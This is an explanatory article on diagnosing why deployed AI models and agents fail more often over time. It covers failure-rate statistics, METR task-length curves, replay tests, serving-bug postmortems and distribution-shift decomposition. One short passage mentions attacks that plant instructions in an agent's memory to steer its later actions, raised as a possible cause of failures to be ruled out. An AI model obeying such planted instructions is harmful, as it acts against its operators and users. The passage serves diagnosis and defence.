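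Waymo's slope of −0.021 means a decline of about 2% a month, or roughly 40% over the two years. With the ordinary Poisson standard error of 0.011, the slope is 1.9 standard errors below zero, which would be weak evidence of improvement. However, Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance of Poisson counts, and with the adjusted standard error of 0.016 the slope is only 1.3 standard errors below zero. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 70% over the two years to a rise of nearly 30%. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress. The evidence of a decline at Cruise and Pony AI remains after the adjustment.

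The adjustment does not show why the counts vary so much. Bad months may cluster, or the company may have changed its mix of cars or routes. Monthly totals also hide differences between cars. An earlier paper, *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), accounted for those differences by modelling the repeated disengagements of individual vehicles, and it also found improvement at some of the companies. Disengagements are an imperfect measure because they miss dangerous driving that nobody interrupts. The companies also kept working on the software in these test fleets, so a falling rate does not show how a frozen model would have performed.

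### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The best-known attempt to fit a changing failure rate to AI agents uses METR's data. METR plots the share of tasks an agent completes against the time a skilled human needs for each. Longer tasks have lower success rates, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation: an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length, its half-life, just as a radioactive sample does:

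success rate = 0.5^(t/half-life).

An agent's failure rate would stay constant over the course of a long task if the task were a chain of subtasks that all had to succeed. The agent would then have an 80% success rate on tasks about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

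A constant failure rate fitted the human results less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant rate implied about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve and found a k below 1 for every model. Ord changed his mind the following month in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but the difference from 1 was significant for every model, and this persuaded him. He estimated that k is typically about 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for humans. The human value fits the earlier puzzle, since a Weibull curve with k = 0.37 and 50% success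 at 1.5 hours gives about 22% at 12 hours.

For an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, the difference between a constant failure rate and k = 0.6 matters most on very short and very long tasks. On four-hour tasks, a constant rate implies 6% success and k = 0.6 implies about 20%. On very short tasks, a constant rate implies the higher success rate. The agent reaches 99% success on tasks of about 52 seconds if the rate is constant, but only on tasks of about three seconds if k is 0.6.

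That last figure is unreliable. Ord notes that METR's own log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99% length 20 times higher. In METR's comparison of several curves on held-out tasks, the two performed about equally well. According to METR, measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, but its whole suite has 228.

### A clock that does not measure age

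Here, t is the time a human would need for the task. METR stresses that this is not the length of time an agent can work independently, and that agents usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do. A k of 0.6 therefore describes how failure rates differ between four-hour and one-hour tasks, not between the twelfth month of a deployment and the first. If every request to the support agent would take a human five minutes, t would stay constant, but the agent's failure rate could still climb from 1.18% to 2.08% over the year.

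Human task time is also an imprecise measure. In its enlarged suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI systems as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, although difficulty does rise with human time below and above that range. Failures per human minute will therefore appear to fall within that range, simply because the tasks take longer without getting much harder.

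### How mixing cases makes the rate appear to fall

A k below 1 seems to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, but it may only mean that the tasks differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to his first paper.

Suppose an agent starts 1,000 long tasks. Half are easy, with a constant 1% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a constant 20% chance. In the first hour, about 5 easy and 100 hard tasks fail, so the pooled failure rate is 10.5%. Because the hard tasks fail much faster, only about 67 of them are left by the tenth hour, alongside 457 easy ones. The pooled rate is then 3.4%, even though each remaining task is as likely to fail per hour as it was at the start.

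Now suppose that every task's failure rate grows by 5% of its current value each hour. By the tenth hour each rate is about 1.55 times its starting value, and by the twentieth about 2.5 times.

| Hour | Pooled failure rate if each task's rate is constant | Pooled failure rate if each task's rate grows 5% an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 2.6% |

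The pooled rate still falls steeply, because the loss of hard tasks outweighs the rising risk in those that remain. It starts to rise only after about hour 17, when almost all the hard tasks are gone. An analyst who fitted a Weibull curve to the first ten hours would conclude that the agent got safer as it worked, even though the risk on every task had risen by half.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the same objection applies to METR's curves. Zhao's model gives each task its own difficulty and assumes that difficulty is distributed the same way at every task length. In that model, the pooled k is only a lower limit on the k within a task. A pooled value of 0.6 could therefore come from tasks with falling, constant or rising failure rates, and more data of the same kind would not show which. When Zhao simulated tasks that all had constant failure rates but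 differed in difficulty, the pooled fit gave a k of 0.53, slightly below the value that changed Ord's mind.

### Separating the task from the mixture

Running the same task twice, across many tasks, shows how much an agent's chance of success varies between tasks. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. If its chance of success is 50% on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. Zhao used the frequency of double successes in METR's repeated runs to estimate k within tasks.

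Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in any of the main analyses. In METR's older data, they pointed to a rising rate for all five of the most capable models. The results from the newer data are less consistent. Most of the ten leading models again showed a rising rate when Zhao used every task, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times.

This method is valid only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be alone, and Zhao's experiments cast doubt on that. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain went on to 48 steps. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. If long software tasks are also harder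 from the start, the success rate will fall quickly as tasks get longer, even if the failure rate never rises during a task.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of ten models over 23,392 episodes, reports that success generally fell faster with task length than a constant failure rate per step would predict. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would have succeeded on 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. However, the average across the ten models was slightly higher on very long tasks (52.1%) than on long ones (50.5%). Adding steps to a task cannot raise the chance of getting every step right, so tasks of different lengths probably also differed in difficulty, which could explain some of the faster decline.

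Measuring accuracy within individual runs avoids comparing one task with another. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the average accuracy of a step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. These averages include steps taken after an agent had already gone wrong, and the agents rarely recovered, so the decline does not establish that an agent becomes more likely to make its first mistake as a run goes on.

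These results leave Ord's original question open. The pooled curves cannot show that agents become safer as a task goes on, and the evidence that they become less safe depends on assumptions that failed when Zhao tested them.

### The same trap in a deployment

An operator can make the same mistake with a chart of weekly failure rates. Suppose the support agent's failure rate on its original service rises from 1.18% at launch to 2.08%, as in the running example, and during the year the company also has it handle 10,000 password resets a week, on which it fails 0.2% of the time. The agent now fails 208 + 20 = 228 times in 20,000 weekly requests, a pooled rate of 1.14%. The chart shows a slight improvement since launch, even though customers of the original service see nearly twice as many failures.

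Losing customers has a similar effect. If those with difficult problems stop using the agent after a bad answer and phone instead, the remaining requests are easier on average, so the measured failure rate falls. Exposure adjustment does not correct for this, because the requests that moved to the phone are missing from both the failures and the total.

To keep new kinds of work from skewing the overall failure rate, the company can sort requests into categories fixed at launch, calculate the rate for each, and weight those rates by each category's share of requests at launch. Password resets had no share at launch, so they get no weight and the overall rate comes to 2.08%. To account for customers who have left, the company has to count how many first-month users still use the agent and grade a sample of the requests that now go to the telephone line.

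## Telling novelty apart from other causes

A rising failure rate looks much the same on a chart whatever its cause. The support agent's weekly failures could climb from 118 to 208 because it was receiving more unfamiliar requests, because errors had built up in its memory, or because the supplier had changed the model without announcing it. Different causes need different remedies. New examples can teach the agent about a product that went on sale last month, but wiping its memory will not, and neither will repair a faulty server.

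### Rival causes and their signs

| Cause | Typical sign in the records |
|---|---|
| Novelty | The extra failures fall on requests unlike those of launch week, and familiar requests fail as rarely as before |
| Accumulated state | The failure rate drops after a reset and then climbs again |
| Serving fault | Failures depend on the server or hardware, and the same request may succeed on a second try |
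| Silent model or prompt update | The rate jumps on one date, and old inputs get different answers |
| Broken data feed | Failures cluster in requests that need one document, database or tool |
| Harder but familiar tasks | The rate is steady within each type and level of difficulty, but the hard types have grown |
| Concept shift | Answers that were right at launch are now wrong |
| Attackers | Failures cluster in a few accounts or in near-copies of one message |
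| Changed reporting | Complaints rise, but the failure rate in blindly graded samples does not |

Some of these signs are weak evidence on their own. A model update raises the failure rate on a single date, but so does a product launch that brings many novel questions. Pan and colleagues cite attacks in which someone plants instructions in an agent's memory to steer its later actions. Wiping the memory stops such an attack but also clears ordinary clutter, so an improvement after a wipe doesn't show which of the two caused the failures.

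A data feed can also go wrong while every component appears to work. Pan and colleagues describe an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

Changed reporting is the easiest explanation to rule out, since it does not affect a graded random sample.

### Running a fresh copy beside the old one

The most informative single test compares two copies of the agent on two sets of requests. The long-running copy is a snapshot of the deployed agent with everything it has stored. The fresh copy has the same weights, instructions and tools but an empty memory. The company gives both copies a random sample of requests from launch week and another from the current week. People then grade the answers without knowing which copy produced them, using the rules in force when each request arrived.

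| Cause of the rise | Fresh copy, launch-week requests | Fresh copy, current requests | Long-running copy, launch-week requests | Long-running copy, current requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.18% | 2.08% | 1.18% | 2.08% |
| Accumulated state | 1.18% | 1.18% | 2.08% | 2.08% |
| Novelty and state, half each | 1.18% | 1.63% | 1.63% | 2.08% |
| Fault or update affecting both copies | 2.08% | 2.08% | 2.08% | 2.08% |
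| Changed reporting only | 1.18% | 1.18% | 1.18% | 1.18% |

If novelty is the cause, both copies do worse on current requests, because they use the same frozen model. If accumulated state is the cause, only the long-running copy does worse, on both sets of requests.

The rise can also appear in the last column alone. Suppose the shop has cut its returns period from 30 days to 14, but the long-running copy still has a stored note of the 30-day period. The note is still correct for launch-week requests, so it causes errors only on current ones. The fresh copy avoids these errors by looking up the current policy. The errors come from old state and a changed world together, and deleting the note would fix them.

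Distinguishing a failure rate of 1.18% from one of 2.08% again takes about 3,100 graded requests per cell. A cell that size would have about 37 failures at the lower rate and 64 at the higher. At two minutes per answer, one person would need about ten weeks to grade all four cells. If novelty and state each caused half the rise, detecting either effect would take about 10,700 requests per cell.

Giving both copies identical requests can reduce the number of requests needed to compare them. If the long-running copy failed on every request the fresh one did, plus another 0.9% of requests, about 900 shared requests would be enough. The real number would be higher because language models' outputs vary from one run to the next. This method does not help when comparing launch week with now, because the requests are different.

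### Why agents that act are hard to replay

Replaying requests is easy with an agent that only answers questions, but with one that issues refunds it would pay customers twice. The company therefore has to run both copies against a simulated order system that holds the records as they stood on the day of each request. Playing back logged tool responses instead fails as soon as a copy looks up something the original agent did not. Conversations pose a similar problem, because a customer's second message depended on the original agent's first reply, and a copy may reply differently.

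Some state also lies outside the agent's memory. Pan and colleagues point out that a persistent agent's behaviour depends on task ledgers, permissions, credentials and the effects of its earlier actions on other systems. Suppose the old agent has filled the order system with errors. Launch-week requests run against clean records and current ones against corrupted records, so both copies do worse on the current ones, just as they would if novelty were the cause. Pakhomov and colleagues found a similar problem when they corrected an agent's history but left its error in the grid. Angry replies to the agent's earlier mistakes have the same effect, because they are hard for a fresh copy too.

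The long-running copy may also remember the right answers to launch-week requests, which would make it seem less degraded than it is. To avoid this, the company can set aside some requests at launch and never show them to the deployed agent. It should also restore the snapshot after every replayed request, so that the test doesn't add to the copy's memory.

If the long-running copy does turn out to be worse, the company can clear its notes, history and files one at a time to find the source. (AgingBench, the benchmark for ageing agents from Zhu and colleagues, has diagnostic probes of its own.)

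### Faults in the servers and the software

A serving fault usually reaches both copies, so all four cells show 2.08%, and the change is visible only by comparison with the lower rate recorded at launch. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had three such faults in August and September 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

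Misrouting raises the overall failure rate by the same arithmetic as novelty. If correctly routed requests failed 1% of the time and misrouted ones 10%, an increase in the misrouted share from 0.8% to 16% would raise the overall failure rate from 1.07% to 2.44%. Anthropic did not publish the two failure rates, so the 1% and 10% come from the running example. On a chart of the overall rate, this increase would look as though users had started asking more unusual questions.

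The routing was also "sticky", so once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. A user's long conversation could therefore keep going wrong while a new one went well, which is the same pattern that accumulated state would produce. The other two bugs were in the code that picks each word of an answer. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

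Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect the increase with the traffic change. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

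A similar episode in spring 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. One changed the default amount of reasoning, another discarded earlier reasoning from a session, and the third added an instruction meant to shorten answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so users described very different symptoms.

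The effects of a software update can be mistaken for those of accumulated state. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of one such case. On 26 March, the company began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive". A comparison of old and new sessions would have shown that the old ones performed worse, and an engineer might well have blamed accumulated clutter rather than missing information. Running the old sessions on the software from before 26 March would have identified the update as the cause. The full test therefore varies software version, memory and inputs, with two settings for each, giving eight combinations.

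Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to months of complaints, and quoted one who welcomed the postmortem but still did not trust it. Outsiders cannot inspect the servers or the list of changes, so they can do little to check the company's account.

### Asking the same questions again

Outsiders can put a fixed set of familiar questions to the system at regular intervals, in a new session each time. If the questions and their right answers stay the same, any change in the system's answers beyond chance must come from the system. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT, using questions from 21 benchmarks in monthly and daily rounds.

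*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Novelty cannot explain either change, because both versions of each model answered the same questions.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much the answers varied by chance. Between March and June, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey. When the researchers ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's answers differed between runs. Comparing answers one by one can also reveal changes that don't show up in an average. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

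It was less clear what had changed in GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that its behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost ability. They were responding to the first version of the study, which used 500 numbers, all of them prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". Neither model could really do the task, and only the default guess had changed.

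The revised study added 500 composites and still found that accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. But Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had used only composites with no prime factor below 30. Roughly 95% of composites in that range have a prime factor below 30, and many can be recognised from their last digit. The March model may have recognised easy composites without being able to test hard ones, which would make the two results compatible.

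The result of the programming test depends even more on what counts as a failure. Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June model put formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March. An operator whose program ran the output directly would have been right to record far more failures, even though the model's code had improved. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability.

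One theory is that people notice more of a chatbot's limits as they use it more, which would increase complaints about a model that had not changed. Zou told *Scientific American* ("Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time") that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

For the support agent, the company should run its check questions through the whole system and keep the raw answers. If the agent fails more often on these questions, something inside the system or its data has changed. If it does as well as before on them but fails more often on live requests, the cause is probably in the requests or in the rules for answering them.

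### A fault that grows without causing failures

An investigator may find something that is getting worse but is unrelated to the failures. Long-running programs, for example, can gradually use up memory because they do not release all of it after use. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, looked for such leaks in the software that runs language models. They tested for 216 hours in total, split into six separate 36-hour runs, so no server ran for longer than a day and a half.

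Memory use grew in every run, at rates from 1.8 to 157 kilobytes an hour. Even the fastest leak would add only about 110 megabytes in a month. Users would hardly have noticed, because response times, output speed and the share of dropped requests were almost flat. The largest change was a rise of about 2% in one system's typical response time. Cotroneo and Cukic did not grade the answers, so the study gives no evidence that leaks make a model less accurate.

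One server dropped 15.6% of its requests, but it did so throughout the run because it was overloaded. Under a much lighter load, the same software dropped no requests and leaked about three times as fast. The leak therefore seems to depend more on elapsed time than on the number of requests.

They also ran their own comparison, testing an old and a new version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, with each of two hosting methods.

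| Memory growth per hour | Old engine | New engine |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 13 KB | 1.8 KB |
| Inside NVIDIA's Triton server | 157 KB | 5.9 KB |

The old engine leaked about 7 times as fast as the new one when each ran on its own and about 27 times as fast when each ran inside Triton, so neither the engine nor Triton accounts for the leak by itself. But the four combinations used three different releases of vLLM, and each was run only once. The replay test has the same weakness if the company builds its fresh copy from today's software, because the two copies then differ in software as well as memory.

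### Why current requests fail more often

Suppose the replay is clean and both copies fail on 1.18% of launch-week requests and 2.08% of current ones. Accumulated state is then unlikely to be the cause of the increase, but concept shift, attackers and harder familiar tasks would produce the same pattern as novelty.

The company can test for concept shift by regrading its launch-week answers under today's rules. If new rules had raised the failure rate on familiar requests from 1% to 1.92%, the failure rate in the regraded sample would be 2.08%. If novelty were responsible, the rate would stay at 1.18%. Sorting current failures by account and wording should reveal most attacks. Attacks may also be novel inputs, but the company will want to block them rather than teach the agent to answer them.

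To check whether harder tasks explain a rise in failures, the company needs to compare recent requests with launch-week requests of similar difficulty. Suppose the agent fails on 0.5% of simple requests and 3.9% of complex ones, and 20% of launch-week requests are complex. The overall failure rate is 1.18%. If the complex share grows to about 46%, the rate reaches 2.08%, even though every request is of a familiar kind and the failure rate within each group is unchanged. The company needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the agent's success, such as how long a human takes. It also has to examine requests with no launch-week match separately, since those are the most likely to be novel.

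The score from an out-of-distribution detector can also help separate novelty from other causes. In the running example, all the extra failures are on novel requests, and familiar requests still fail 1% of the time. If accumulated state had instead raised all failure rates by the same proportion, familiar requests would fail 1.76% of the time. Novel requests already failed ten times as often as familiar ones at launch, so a link between score and failure is not enough to show that novelty caused the rise. Novelty can explain the rise only if high-scoring requests have become more common or now fail more often. The scoring method must be in place before anyone looks at the failures, and the comparison should be within one type of task, because unusual requests are often also long and complicated.

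The most convincing check is to remove the supposed cause. The company could list the new kinds of request, pick half of them at random, and give the agent worked examples of those. If lack of examples is the problem, the failure rate on the chosen kinds should drop from 10% towards 1%, while the rate on the others stays at 10%. About 100 graded requests in each half would be enough to detect a difference that large. But if the examples contain a new returns policy, they would also fix failures caused by concept shift. And if failures on familiar requests drop too, the examples may simply be making the agent more careful.

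### Splitting a rise into changed inputs and changed answers

Statisticians commonly divide a rise in a system's failure rate into two parts. The first is the rise that would have occurred if the inputs had changed but the failure rate on each kind of input had stayed the same. The rest comes from higher failure rates on the same kinds of input. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) takes this standard split as its starting point. The method requires a failure rate at launch for each kind of input, but the launch data contain none for requests about a product that did not exist then.

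Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get round this by comparing failure rates only on inputs that both periods share. Write p₀(x) and p₁(x) for how common input x is at launch and now, and r₀(x) and r₁(x) for the failure rate on it. They define an artificial mix of inputs, S, in which the weight of each input is proportional to

p₀(x) × p₁(x) / (p₀(x) + p₁(x)).

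S gives no weight to an input that is absent from either period. The change in the failure rate then breaks into three steps. As a simple example, if familiar and novel requests are treated as just two kinds of input, S contains 3.6% novel requests and has a failure rate of 1.32%.

| Step | What it measures | Running example | If only the shop's rules had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From r₀ on launch inputs to r₀ on S | More of the inputs that were already hard at launch | +0.14 points | 0 |
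| From r₀ on S to r₁ on S | The same inputs failing more often | 0 | +0.90 points |
| From r₁ on S to r₁ on current inputs | Inputs that were rare or absent at launch | +0.76 points | 0 |

Novelty accounts for the whole rise in the running example, but 0.14 points of it are counted in the row for inputs that were already hard. Cai and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two input terms is somewhat arbitrary, so adding them together is safer.

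With real data, the input distributions p₀ and p₁ are unknown, so the analyst trains a classifier to predict which period each input came from. The inputs whose period the classifier cannot determine get the most weight. The analyst then estimates the failure rates from graded samples of both periods.

Cai and colleagues tried the method on a model that used census data to predict whether a person had a job. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where they trained it, but only 61% of the time in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relation between inputs and answers, with a standard error of about one point. The researchers had left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it. Adding education raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%. An apparent change in the relation between inputs and answers can therefore mean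 that the model lacks information, rather than that the world works differently.

In another trial, the training data included nobody over 25. The method assigned 17.2 points of the drop in accuracy, nearly all of it, to inputs that were rare or absent in training. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but had too many young ones, giving the older people more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without collecting more data.

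A fix can also shift a drop in accuracy from one cause to another. Cai and colleagues examined a method that makes new satellite images look like old ones to a classifier. It cut the drop due to changed inputs from about 7.4 points to 1.7, but the drop due to changed answers grew from zero to 5.3, and overall accuracy on the new images was no better.

The method assumes that the two periods have inputs in common. Questions about a brand-new product, for example, have no earlier answers to compare with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of changed answers is ill-defined without shared inputs, and proposes a replacement that can be estimated from data.

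The split also assumes the model is the same in both periods. If an update or a cluttered memory makes the agent fail more often on familiar requests, those failures fall into the middle row of the table along with concept shift. The company should therefore run the calculation on the fresh copy's answers from the replay.

### Sharing the blame among several causes

When two things change at once, how much of the rise in failures an analyst attributes to each depends on which one they count first. Suppose the share of novel requests to the support agent rises from 2% to 12%, and a rule change raises its failure rate on familiar requests from 1% to 3%, while its failure rate on novel requests stays at 10%. Its overall failure rate rises 2.66 points, from 1.18% to 3.84%. Novelty accounts for 0.90 points of that rise if counted first, but 0.70 if counted after the rule change, because the rule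 change narrows the gap between the failure rates on familiar and novel requests.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) settle this in *Why did the Model Fail?* with the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint result among the players. It averages each cause's contribution over all orders of the causes. Here it assigns (0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 0.80 points to novelty and the other 1.86 to the rule change.

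Zhang and colleagues' method can divide a drop in performance among many variables, but the analyst must know which variables cause which and have measured all of them. The causes must also be able to change independently, and inputs seen in the new period must have been possible in the old one. In one of their examples, the correct attribution for the same drop in the same model reverses depending on whether the input causes the answer or the answer causes the input. The data alone generally cannot show which is true.

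Researchers tested the method on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing some of the older patients, and applied it to hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Adding older patients from the Midwest to the training data shrank the performance gap between the regions by 36.6%. When data from only 250 Southern patients was available, this worked better than retraining on that data alone or on both regions' data combined.

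Later methods need less prior knowledge or give more detail. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) attributes a drop in performance to individual variables without needing a causal graph. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* looks for groups of people for whom performance has declined by a large amount that an average would hide, then searches for the variables behind the decline. An expert must first decide how large a group and how large a decline would matter. *ShapShift* (2026) finds that earlier methods still either rely on strong assumptions about the data or give only a coarse breakdown of the drop.

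*TRACE* (2026) bounds how much the error on the original data changes when an operator replaces a model with one trained on newer data. The bound uses four quantities, including how far the inputs have shifted and how much the two models' answers differ. It assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer to any given input stays the same, so it would not suit a shop that had just rewritten its returns policy.

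Banks face the same problem when a credit score becomes worse at separating people who repay from people who default. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) tests whether a different mix of borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to decay of the model itself. That last step is risky because a bank could blame the model and spend months rebuilding it when the actual cause was, for example, a broken data feed that recorded every applicant's income as zero.

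## What happened to the accuracy of frozen models over time

The support agent is invented, so its rise from 1.18% to 2.08% is not evidence of how fast real models decline. The best evidence comes from frozen models that store nothing between uses, because accumulated state cannot affect them. Researchers usually train such a model on records up to a certain date and test it on later ones, so they don't have to wait years for results. The software also stays the same, so any decline has to come from the data.

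### What the 91% counts

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested four standard types of model (a linear regression, a random forest, boosted decision trees and a neural network) on 32 data sets and found degradation over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and data set. This is the source of the widely repeated statistic that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time. However, the study did not survey deployed systems, and the paper gives no threshold for how much worse a model had to get before it counted as degraded.

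The data sets cover only four industries. They record flight delays at 15 US airports, the closing prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. The results from the 15 airports are closer to repeated measurements of one problem than to independent tests.

The researchers ran 20,000 trials for each combination. In each trial, they trained a model on a year of data ending on a random date, tested it on data from a random number of days later, and divided its mean squared error by the error at the time of training. They chose data without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at the start.

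Some models failed abruptly after working well for a year or more. Others got worse slowly, or kept the same typical error while the gap between their better and worse trials widened. The errors of some airport and clinic models rose and fell on a yearly cycle, so a model could do worse at six months old than at twelve. A neural network trained on three months of weather had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year, presumably because it had never seen some of the seasons. Some models hardly declined at all. A linear regression stayed accurate for several years on the same data that a neural network failed on after a year.

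The expected error of a frozen model with no stored state cannot change unless the data do, so Vela and colleagues go too far in concluding that model ageing is a separate phenomenon from data drift. Their comparison does show that some models tolerate much more change than others. For example, a linear regression can predict a stock price higher than any in its training data, but a random forest cannot. The study does not separate the effect of novel inputs of this kind from the effect of changes in the right answer for a given input.

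### Six tasks that were chosen because they decline

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, assembled a benchmark of six tasks from dated records. They trained models on the earlier years and compared their scores on held-out data from those years with their scores on later ones. These are the results for ordinary training:

| Task | Years covered | Score in training years | Score in later years |
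|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student from a yearbook photograph | 1930–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from a satellite image | 2002–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| Topic of a news story from its headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Subject of a research paper from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% |

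All the scores are accuracies except the one for deaths, which is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. The average drop is 11.5 points. The yearbook model's error rate rose the most, from 2.0% to 20.5%. Yearbook accuracy was higher on photographs from 1991–96 than on those from 1981–86, so it did not fall steadily over time.

The table cannot show how common decline is, because Yao and colleagues included only data sets on which performance dropped substantially and gradually. Their appendix describes two that they rejected. On a rainfall task, the drop was too small, with accuracy of 46.1% on later months, compared with 47.6% when the training data included some of those months. On a task that involved predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.36 on later years, compared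 with 0.72 when the training data included some of those years, but most of the drop came suddenly, in 2017, rather than gradually as the benchmark required.

Yao and colleagues also compared ordinary training with a dozen alternatives, several designed for changing data, and found that none was consistently better. They acknowledge that they did not separate covariate shift from concept shift.

### When the later data are harder

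A model can score lower on later data because those data are harder, in which case a new model would also score lower on them. Yao and colleagues attributed the drops they measured to distribution shift, not difficulty. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, in *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026), tested this on the yearbook photographs and satellite images by dividing an old model's accuracy on a given year by the accuracy of a model trained on that year.

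Around 1970, one model's accuracy on the photographs fell from about 99% in the training period to 77% in the years that followed. It was still about 90% as accurate as a model trained on the later photographs would have been, which implies that such a model would have reached only about 86%. Roughly 13 of the 22 lost points therefore came from the later photographs being harder to classify, because men's and women's portraits had become more alike. The other 9 came from the model's age, and retraining could have recovered only those.

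Difficulty explains only part of the drop in accuracy. On the satellite images, a conventionally trained model was only about 75% as accurate as newly trained ones. Iovine and colleagues also estimated that models trained with most methods stay usable for about five years, but they counted a model as usable until it fell below 60% of a new model's accuracy, and few operators would wait that long to replace one.

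*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compared how fast different kinds of model decline by training 21 image models on yearbook photographs up to successive dates and testing each on later years. Convolutional networks, which process images by combining small local features, started at about 93% accuracy and averaged 79% on future years, a drop of nearly 14 points. The simplest network lost only 7 points, from about 69% to 62%. Models that combined a frozen, pretrained image encoder with a small trained layer fell in between, with drops of about 8 to 10 points.

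Holzinger and Colletti infer that the most accurate model at launch is often the least robust later, because it relies on details that go out of fashion. However, guessing gets half of these photographs right, and the simplest network lost more of its margin over guessing (about 37%) than the convolutional networks did (about 32%). The convolutional networks were still 17 points more accurate on future years, on average, and lost that lead only at the longest time gaps. An operator who retrains every few years would therefore do better with a convolutional network, even though its accuracy falls by more points.

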